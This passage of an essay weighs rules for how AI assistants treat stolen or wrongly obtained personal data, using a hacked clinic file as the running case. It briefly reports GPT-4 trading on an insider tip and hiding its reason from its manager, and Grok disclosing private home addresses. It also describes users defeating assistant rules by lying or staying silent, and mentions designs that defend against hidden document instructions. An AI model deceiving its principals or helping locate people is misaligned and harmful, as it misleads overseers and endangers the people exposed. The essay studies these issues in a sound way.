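Most of these experiments are only indirectly relevant to provenance rules. They measure whether a model can set something aside, which any rule against relying on stolen information requires. But the material was random scores, failed solutions, and secrets made of arbitrary words or numbers, and none of it was stolen. The experiments therefore can't show whether "this page was hacked" works better or worse as a reason than "this solution is wrong".

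A well-known 2023 experiment came closer. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock trader at a struggling firm. The model received an insider's tip about a coming merger and had been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading. It traded on the tip anyway, then consistently hid the real reason from its manager.

The ban on insider trading depends on where the information came from, since a trader who predicts the merger from public news may buy the same shares. GPT-4 is old now, and it was under pressure to make money, so the experiment tested whether the model was willing to obey the rule more than whether it was able to. Obeying the rule is also harder than it looks. If a trader was already planning to buy the shares before hearing the tip, just not buying them doesn't show good faith, because the tip has still changed the decision.

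Newer tests are mostly based on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity and measure whether models respect the conditions under which people share information. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), Ebead, Formanek and Leibo simulated conversations in which one model held a private detail, such as a bank account number, and another tried to get it. They varied whether the situation called for the detail and whether the asker was entitled to it. In their basic setup with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model holding the detail always shared it when both conditions held and never shared it when neither did.

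In the difficult cases, the information was needed, but the wrong person asked for it. For example, a billing office might need a student's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asks for them. Holders disclosed the information more often in these cases than when the situation didn't call for it. Someone who wants Dana's record could exploit this by claiming that a hospital urgently needs it. However, Ebead and colleagues varied only who was asking and why, not how the holder had got the information.

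Real legal cases are harder for models. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. The most accurate setup was right 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a system that permitted everything would have been right about 91% of the time.

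*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how leaving out a private detail affects both privacy and the usefulness of a reply. Seven models drafted replies for users who had something to hide, such as a health problem, and another model then asked natural follow-up questions. On a scale where 1 means that a reader could identify the detail exactly and 0.5 means that they could identify the right category, leaving the detail out lowered the average score from about 0.29 to 0.16, while the replies kept 86.6% of their usefulness.

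Vague answers did worse than saying nothing, because they narrowed down the possibilities and prompted questions. That counts against writing "medical appointments" in the pregnant user's note about her missed mornings. Replacing the truth with a plausible false reason kept 98.5% of the usefulness, but that doesn't seem to justify having the assistant lie to her colleagues.

A clean test of a provenance rule would give an assistant the same page twice, described once as a court record and once as a hacked file, and compare what it did. It would also need a third run without the page, to show whether the assistant had set the page aside or overcorrected. None of the model experiments described here does this. *PrivacySkills* comes nearest. Its agents opened the confidential source less often when labels showed how intrusive each source was, but they were choosing what to read, not setting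 aside something they had already read. The 1997 study of jurors came closer to the clean test because it varied the reason for ignoring a piece of evidence.

### Keeping the file away from the model

If a model can't reliably ignore a file, a developer can stop it from reading the file. Thornton and colleagues built a system called Privacy Conductor that does this for an organisation's own documents. A person in authority, or a law, sets the policy, and every document has a label that lists who may receive it. A simple program called a gate checks the label before the model gets any text.

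Suppose Dana's clinic uses such a system. After the break-in, the clinic's security team downloaded a copy of the posted files for its investigation and labeled it so that only security staff can access it. A nurse asks the clinic's assistant which of Dana's drugs could cause drowsiness.

1. The clinic's login system tells the gate that the user is a nurse and that Dana is one of her patients.
2. A search finds three documents that might help: Dana's medication list, a letter about her bill, and the security team's copy of the hacked file. It returns only their identifiers.
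3. The gate reads the three labels. It permits the medication list, because nurses may read it and this nurse looks after Dana. It refuses the bill, which is for billing staff, and the hacked copy.
4. The system fetches the medication list and puts it in the assistant's context window.
5. The assistant answers from the list.

The assistant has never seen the hacked copy, so it can't repeat or rely on it. The nurse can't change the gate's decision by rewording her question, because the gate doesn't use the question as input. In tests on 2,520 combinations of requester and document from an invented clinic, the gate followed its policy every time.

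That perfect score depends on the labels, which Thornton and colleagues wrote by hand. When models wrote the labels, they judged a document's sensitivity correctly 78% to 86% of the time, but in the worst case they got the list of permitted readers right for only 23% of documents. When models labelled the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the model and its settings. Thornton and colleagues conclude that people should write the policy.

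The published system isn't really built for provenance rules, though it could easily be adapted to apply them. Its labels already record the setting a document came from, but the gate doesn't use that field in its decision. The clinic's label in my example works only because somebody knew about the theft and restricted the readers. To apply the rule automatically, the clinic would need to add a field for origin and make the gate check it.

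The gate can also keep honest users from information they need. Because a label covers a whole document, a clerk who needs only the billing code from a record gets nothing if the record also contains a diagnosis. If the gate lets the assistant explain that a stolen file about Dana was withheld, the user learns that the file exists. If the gate withholds the file without notifying the assistant, the assistant has no sign that anything is missing and may give an incomplete answer.

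### Labels that follow the data

A check before retrieval doesn't help when the model has to read the stolen file. For example, the clinic's security team may want an agent to go through the hacked copy, work out which patients to warn and publish a notice on the clinic's website. The restriction then has to keep applying to whatever the agent takes from the file.

Two systems from 2025 work roughly this way. In CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, one model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a small program, without seeing any untrusted documents. A second model extracts details from the documents but can't take actions. The surrounding software records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this before the agent sends or publishes anything. FIDES, from Microsoft, also labels data and can hide a value from the planning model while still letting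 the agent pass it along. Both systems mainly defend against malicious instructions hidden in documents, but the same labels could enforce a rule about stolen data.

For the clinic's notice, the second model would extract a list of names from the hacked copy, and the software would mark the list "from the breach, security staff only". If the plan included putting the names on the website, the software would block that step. This works even if the model has misinterpreted the rule.

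The software would also stop the sentence "About 14,000 patients are affected", because the agent got that number by counting labeled names, so the number is labeled too. The number is harmless and patients need it, so a person would have to approve its release. After a few steps, nearly everything the agent produces may have the label, and staff who must approve everything will soon approve it without looking.

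Inherited labels also work badly when sources are independent. If the agent reads Dana's diagnosis in both the hacked file and her newspaper interview and writes one summary, the summary gets the restriction even though the interview alone would support it. A simple label only lists the sources, so it doesn't record whether the summary needed all of them or just one, which the provenance polynomials were designed to do. The software could instead run the step again without the hacked file and check whether it reaches the same conclusion, which would roughly double the computation for that step.

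CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test for agents, moderately fewer than the 84% completed by an agent without its protections. That drop seems reasonable for an agent with access to medical files, though a person planning a holiday might not accept it.

Neither approach helps much when a user pastes a page into an ordinary chat, because the page enters the context window directly and without a trustworthy label.

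### Facts learned in training

These methods don't work on a diagnosis that the model learned in training, because there is no separate file that a gate could withhold and no value in the context window that a label could track. A developer can add a filter that blocks answers about Dana's health, but that would be a content rule, so it would also block a quotation from her interview.

The developer could remove the diagnosis itself by retraining the model from scratch without the clinic's file. This is the only method that clearly gives the right result, provided the developer finds every copy, but it's far too expensive for one person's record. The cheaper alternative is unlearning. In its simplest form, the developer continues training the finished model but reverses the usual adjustment, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the text about Dana. The developer also trains it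 on ordinary text to keep it from getting worse at everything else.

A model that no longer states a fact may still contain it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used unlearning methods to try to remove a set of facts from a model. They then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removing it. Newer methods may do better, but European regulators still treated unlearning as difficult in 2026.

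Unlearning is also too imprecise for a provenance rule. If the model learned the diagnosis from both the hacked file and the interview, the rule requires removing only what came from the file. Retraining without the file would do that, because the interview would still be in the training data. Unlearning targets the diagnosis itself, so it would probably suppress what the model learned from the interview too. If the assistant can search the web, the developer would still have to keep the clinic's file out of its search results, because the assistant may find it again when somebody asks about Dana.

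## Five possible rules, tested on the same six requests

A developer who wants an assistant to handle files like Dana's has to choose a rule and write it down. These five cover most of the options that judges, editors and AI companies have argued about:

- A, the content-only rule: ignore how anyone obtained the information, and judge each request by what the information is and what harm its use may do.
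- B, the total ban: never use personal information that the assistant knows somebody obtained wrongly.
- C, the acquisition rule: never help anyone obtain personal information wrongly, and judge later use by content and harm.
- D, the participation rule: refuse only when the assistant knows, or has strong reason to know, that somebody obtained the information wrongly and that the user took part.
- E, the weighing rule: count a wrongful origin as one reason against using the information, which the public interest or the interest of the person concerned can outweigh.

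### Why someone might choose each rule

Harm usually comes from how a fact is used rather than how it was obtained, and the content-only rule protects people from that harm. It also doesn't require the assistant to investigate a document's history, which the assistant usually can't do.

The total ban gives users little to argue about. Someone who has admitted that a file is stolen can't get a summary by claiming that it would serve the public interest. If every popular assistant followed the ban, it might also reduce the value of stolen files more than the other rules would, because thieves would know in advance that there were no exceptions.

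The acquisition rule makes the assistant responsible for its own conduct. It must not log in with a leaked password or guess the code to somebody's phone, even to find a harmless fact, but it doesn't have to treat everyone who reads a stolen document as if they had stolen it. The judges in *Pearson v. Dodd* similarly considered the intrusion separately from the publication.

The participation rule targets the wrongdoer. A refusal is most likely to deter someone when the user is the thief, and refusing a nurse because of a hacker she has never met penalises the wrong person. Because the rule requires strong evidence, it also avoids refusing most of the innocent users whom a stolen-file detector would flag by mistake.

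The weighing rule comes closest to how careful people already decide. Canadian judges, the Guardian's editors and ethicists who write about hacked datasets all treat it as a serious matter when information was wrongly obtained, but accept that a good enough reason for using it can outweigh that.

### The requests and the answers

The rules are easier to compare on fixed cases. In each of these, the assistant knows the facts given.

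- The breach victim: Dana asks what the clinic breach revealed about her, and the assistant can open the posted files.
- The reporter: A reporter pastes in files that a civil servant leaked without permission and asks for a summary. They suggest that a minister steered a contract to a relative.
- The employer: An employer asks whether a job applicant appears in the records of a hacked dating site.
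- The spouse: Someone pastes in ten years of messages, says they copied them secretly from their partner's phone, and wants a list of every mention of another man.
- The reported fact: A user asks which illness made an actress leave a film. The diagnosis came from a hack, and hundreds of newspapers have printed it.
- The home address: A stranger asks where a private person lives and gives no reason. The address is lawfully on a public property register.

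The table treats each rule as the assistant's only rule about personal information.

| Request | A: content only | B: total ban | C: acquisition | D: participation | E: weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach victim | Help | Refuse | Help | Help | Help |
| Reporter | Help | Refuse | Help | Help | Probably help |
| Employer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Refuse |
| Spouse | Probably refuse | Refuse | Probably refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
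| Reported fact | Help | Refuse | Help | Help | Probably help |
| Home address | Refuse | Help | Refuse | Help | Refuse, because of the possible harm |

The content-only rule and the acquisition rule give the same answers because none of these users wants help getting information improperly. They could differ if the spouse asked the assistant to guess the phone's passcode to check the partner's flight time. The content-only rule might allow this because a flight time is usually harmless, but the acquisition rule wouldn't.

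### The breach victim

Only the total ban makes the assistant refuse Dana, and none of the moral arguments for avoiding stolen information supports refusing her. Telling her what is in her own record doesn't expose it to anyone new or benefit the thief, and it helps the person the thief wronged. She may also need the answer soon, because she can't decide whom to warn until she knows what strangers can read.

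Have I Been Pwned, a website that lets people check whether their email address appears in a data breach, does something similar for the public. It works entirely with data from breaches, so it couldn't operate under a total ban. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that anyone can search most of the breaches, but 87 are "sensitive" because people could suffer if others found them there. Only the verified owner of an email address can search for it in those. Since every record comes from a breach, the site decides what to show based on the content and who is asking.

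A supporter of the ban could add an exception for people who ask about themselves. But the nurse checking for altered pages would then need an exception too, as would Dana's solicitor and the reporter. Each exception is reasonable, but each assumes that somebody's interest can outweigh the theft, so the ban would gradually turn into the weighing rule.

### The employer and the spouse

The best-known hacked dating site is Ashley Madison, whose slogan encouraged people to have affairs. The July 2015 breach affected 30.8 million email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Ashley Madison Data Breach* (2015). Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, describes the consequences in *Who Decides Who Doesn't Deserve Privacy* (2026). Websites named members, churches contacted the spouses of parishioners they found in the data, and an Australian radio station invited listeners to ring in and check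 on their partners. People lost their jobs, and some died.

An address in the data didn't show that its owner had wanted an affair. Some members joined while single and married later, others were trying to catch a partner they suspected, and some accounts used the names and addresses of people who had never agreed to join. An employer who rejects an applicant because of such a record may be both unfair to the applicant and wrong about them. These reasons are about harm and accuracy, so the assistant can refuse under the content-only rule without considering the hack.

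Under the participation rule, the assistant runs the employer's search because the employer had no part in the hack. That is hard to defend because the applicant still needs protection from the employer, even if the employer is not to blame for the theft. A developer who liked this rule would have to add a content rule for sensitive facts.

The spouse's request is a better argument for considering how information was obtained. Suppose another couple have agreed to go through their messages together, and one of them pastes in the same text with the same request. Under the content-only rule, the assistant has to treat both users alike, so it must either refuse the couple who agreed or help the spouse who copied the messages in secret. The participation rule easily distinguishes the two cases.

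A defender of the content-only rule could reply that secret copying suggests a controlling partner, and so a greater risk of harm. That seems right, but it relies on how the spouse got the messages, which the content-only rule doesn't allow.

### The address on the register

Nobody obtained the home address wrongly, so neither the total ban nor the participation rule gives the assistant a reason to withhold it. The assistant refuses under the weighing rule, but only because of the harm a stranger could do with the address.

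That harm is real. Justin Sherman of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, describes in *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) how violent people have for decades found their victims through data brokers that copy public records, link them to names and sell the results. Putting the register online removes most of the effort of looking someone up, as it did with the court records that Nissenbaum studied. A name and an approximate age are often enough to find someone through a data broker.

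An assistant can make the search easier still. In December 2025, reporters at the technology site Futurism gave xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Ten of the searches immediately produced a correct, current home address, and seven more produced an old one, as Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. Grok flatly declined only once. It also gave phone numbers and relatives' names that nobody had asked for. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classified the disclosures as harm that had already occurred. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks from language models, warns more generally that models can turn harmless-looking public data into a means of stalking.

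ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests from the Futurism reporters. But when Sherman asked Gemini where else to look for someone's address, it named several people-search sites. ChatGPT first described only general kinds of places to look, then named ten data brokers when asked. Sherman tested the models of a year ago and didn't name a person to find, so the test shows little about how they would have handled a determined stalker. It does show that a rule against disclosing an address also needs to cover directions for finding it.

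A supporter of provenance rules could also count information as wrongfully obtained when someone has moved it out of its proper setting, such as from a tax office to a search engine. Nissenbaum's theory would support objecting to such a move. But the original register is lawful, so the objection would be to the new recipient and the ease of searching. Even a perfect rule about wrongful acquisition would therefore not cover all of privacy.

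### Four tests

A rule needs more than good answers to these six requests, because an assistant has to apply it to strangers who may be lying. The next table shows how each rule does on four tests.

| Rule | Does it give one verdict per case? | Can the model observe what the rule depends on? | Can a user defeat it? | Whom does it wrongly refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: content only | Usually, though harm takes judgment | The content, but only some of the harm | By lying about the purpose | People with good reasons to want sensitive facts |
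| B: total ban | Yes, once the developer defines "use" | Only if the file or the user reveals the wrong | By staying silent | Breach victims, reporters, the clinic's security staff |
| C: acquisition | Yes for acquisition, and otherwise as for content only | Usually, because the assistant would be doing the acquiring | By claiming to own the account | The same people as content only, and people locked out of their own accounts |
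| D: participation | Yes, once the developer defines "took part" | Rarely | By staying silent | People who copied evidence of abuse |
| E: weighing | Often not | Only a small part of it | By staying silent or lying | Anyone with a good reason who explains it badly |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers a sensible standard for the first test. When one reader answers a realistic request, another should be able to tell clearly whether the answer follows the rules.

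The acquisition rule's verdict on Dana's request depends on whether opening the clinic's posted files counts as obtaining them wrongly. It might under the UK's Data Protection Act, since the clinic hasn't agreed to let anyone download its files. If the rule followed that law, the assistant might have to refuse Dana after all. The table of verdicts uses a narrower definition, under which obtaining information wrongly means getting past a password or other barrier, or persuading someone else to do so.

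The participation rule has a similar problem with the reporter. Giving the civil servant a stolen password clearly counts as taking part in the leak, unlike just waiting for it. But the reporter might have told the civil servant which files would be most useful, and it's unclear under the rule whether that counts.

Models also disagree about broadly worded rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had several models judge whether the same behaviour satisfied a given rule. For some of the broadest rules, such as one requiring "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models failed to reach a unanimous judgement in more than 85% of the scenarios. Guidance on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement. The weighing rule is similarly broad, since a developer would have to explain what counts as the public interest and how much of it would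 outweigh a theft.

A firm rule may also weaken when it is one of many. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models judging the same scenario were less likely to find that it violated a rule when they saw the full set of rules than when they saw that rule alone. This happened even with rules that OpenAI lets no user override, including one about preventing imminent harm. The models were judging behaviour rather than choosing their own, so an assistant might not show the same weakness. But a developer should test a ban alongside all the other rules before relying on it.

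The second test is about evidence. OpenAI points out that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. The participation rule depends on whether the information was wrongly obtained and whether the user took part, and both facts are usually hidden from the assistant. If it recognised the wrong in half of the relevant cases, and the user's part in a third of those, it would refuse only one guilty user in six.

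A model may not act on the relevant information even when it has it. *MemArena* (2026) gave two small open models the memories stored on a person's device, along with the owner's contacts and the name of whoever was asking. The models still disclosed between 94% and 99% of the facts they should have withheld from that person. The researchers also wanted to find out whether a false claim of permission would increase disclosure, but the rate was already too high to rise much. Larger models may do much better.

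### Silence and lies

If a rule makes the assistant help unless it learns of a wrong, a user can get around it by leaving out the wrong. The spouse gets past the total ban and the participation rule by not saying where the messages came from. A user has to lie to get around a rule that makes the assistant refuse unless it learns of a good reason. That is slightly harder, because some people who would leave out an awkward fact won't invent a false one. Refusing by default also lets the content-only rule protect the home address from a stranger who gives no reason for wanting it.

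A user could exploit the most sympathetic verdict in the table by lying, though. The employer could paste in the applicant's name and write, "This is me. What did the dating site leak about me?" OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recognises this problem in an example where a father of two describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a political candidate. The approved answer avoids persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get such material by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

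Have I Been Pwned guards against impostors by emailing a unique link to the address in question and showing sensitive results only after someone clicks it, as Hunt explained in *Here's how I'm going to handle Ashley*. A company could build a similar check into its assistant. Without one, the assistant could still tell Dana which kinds of data the clinic lost and how to get her own entry from the clinic. This would help her without giving an impostor anything specific.

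Mozilla's *Ashley Madison*, a page from a similar service, warns that an email check fails if someone else can open the person's email. A spouse who has copied ten years of messages may well be able to do that.

Developers can also decide how much an assistant should trust its users. Askell and colleagues let businesses that build on Claude tell it to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public, whatever they say about themselves. A bank might want that setting. A newspaper whose staff have all logged in could instead tell Claude to trust what they say about themselves, which would make the reporter's request much easier to grant.

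### People whom the assistant should have helped

Under the participation rule, the assistant wrongly refuses few people, but some of them need help badly. Suppose a woman has secretly copied messages in which her husband tells a friend how he plans to hurt her. She wants the assistant to put them in date order for her solicitor. The assistant has to refuse because she says she copied them herself. The weighing rule lets it help, because her safety plainly matters more than his privacy. The content-only rule would probably let it help too.

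The content-only rule also leads the assistant to refuse people with legitimate requests. A process server may need a home address to deliver court papers, and someone who finds a lost dog may need one to return it. These people can often get what they need elsewhere, so refusing them usually does less harm than refusing the woman with the messages.

An assistant can reveal too much or withhold too much, and it is easy to notice only one of these mistakes. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about assistants that are preachy or paternalistic. The first would be interested in an assistant that told the employer about the dating site, and the second in one that wouldn't tell Dana what a thief had posted about her.

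### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated how much the law should decide in advance. A speed limit is a rule, while a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court later decides exactly what it means. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives an example of a rule from Harris County, where courts must promptly release people accused of minor offences unless a listed exception applies, so judges have little room to decide otherwise. The total ban on stolen information is also a rule in this sense, but the weighing rule, despite its name, is a standard.

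The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compared their costs. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and a standard costs *S* to write and *s* each time. With *R* greater than *S* and *s* greater than *r*, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses is more than

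(*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

If a detailed rule took 500 more hours to write but saved half a minute per request, it would make up that time after 60,000 requests. A popular assistant could receive that many questions about personal information very quickly. Saving the model's own time matters little, so most of the benefit would go to users who want to know what the assistant will do and staff who have to check whether it did the right thing.

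Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily work out how it applies before they act. People who have to plan around an assistant also benefit from knowing in advance what it will do. A reporter who knows that the assistant will summarise leaked files can rely on it before a deadline. Under the weighing rule, the reporter has to paste in the files to find out whether it will help. The uncertainty also weakens any deterrent effect, since a hacker can hope that the assistant will help in the next conversation.

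The weighing rule's advantage is accuracy. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it covers cases it shouldn't, and underinclusive when it misses cases it should cover. The total ban is overinclusive for Dana's request, and it is underinclusive for the home address if it is the whole privacy policy. The weighing rule can avoid both mistakes because it lets the assistant consider any fact. If the assistant knew every fact and weighed each one correctly, this rule would probably produce the best answers of the five.

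But a rule doesn't have to be crude. Kaplow treats whether a law's content is decided in advance or afterwards as separate from how complex the law is. Have I Been Pwned's policy has only two conditions, whether a breach is sensitive and whether the person asking has verified the address, and it gives good answers to both Dana and the employer. Hunt introduced it before the Ashley Madison data became public, so he made the difficult judgment once instead of every time someone searched. A developer can add many more conditions, and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* notes that an algorithm can take account of more factors than a traditional legal rule.

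But nobody can write a condition for every case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI rulebooks with legal theory, cites the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument that judges need some discretion because lawmakers can't specify everything in advance. Later judges use those discretionary decisions to work out what a vague phrase means. An assistant's decision about the reporter's files, however, usually stays in a private conversation. Developers can partly replace precedents by publishing worked examples, which OpenAI tries to choose from difficult cases near the boundary of a rule.

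Examples work only if the people writing them agree on the answers. In early 2026, Hunt classed a breach of WhiteDate, a dating site for white people, as sensitive, although he found white supremacist views in the data. Critics accused him of shielding Nazis. He replied that exposure could have serious consequences for members, and that it wasn't his place to expose people for beliefs he disliked. With another site, where some users had written prompts describing child abuse, he kept the data out of public search but made sure the police had it. If an employer asked an assistant whether an applicant for a teaching job was in the WhiteDate records, Hunt and his critics could both follow the weighing rule and give opposite answers.
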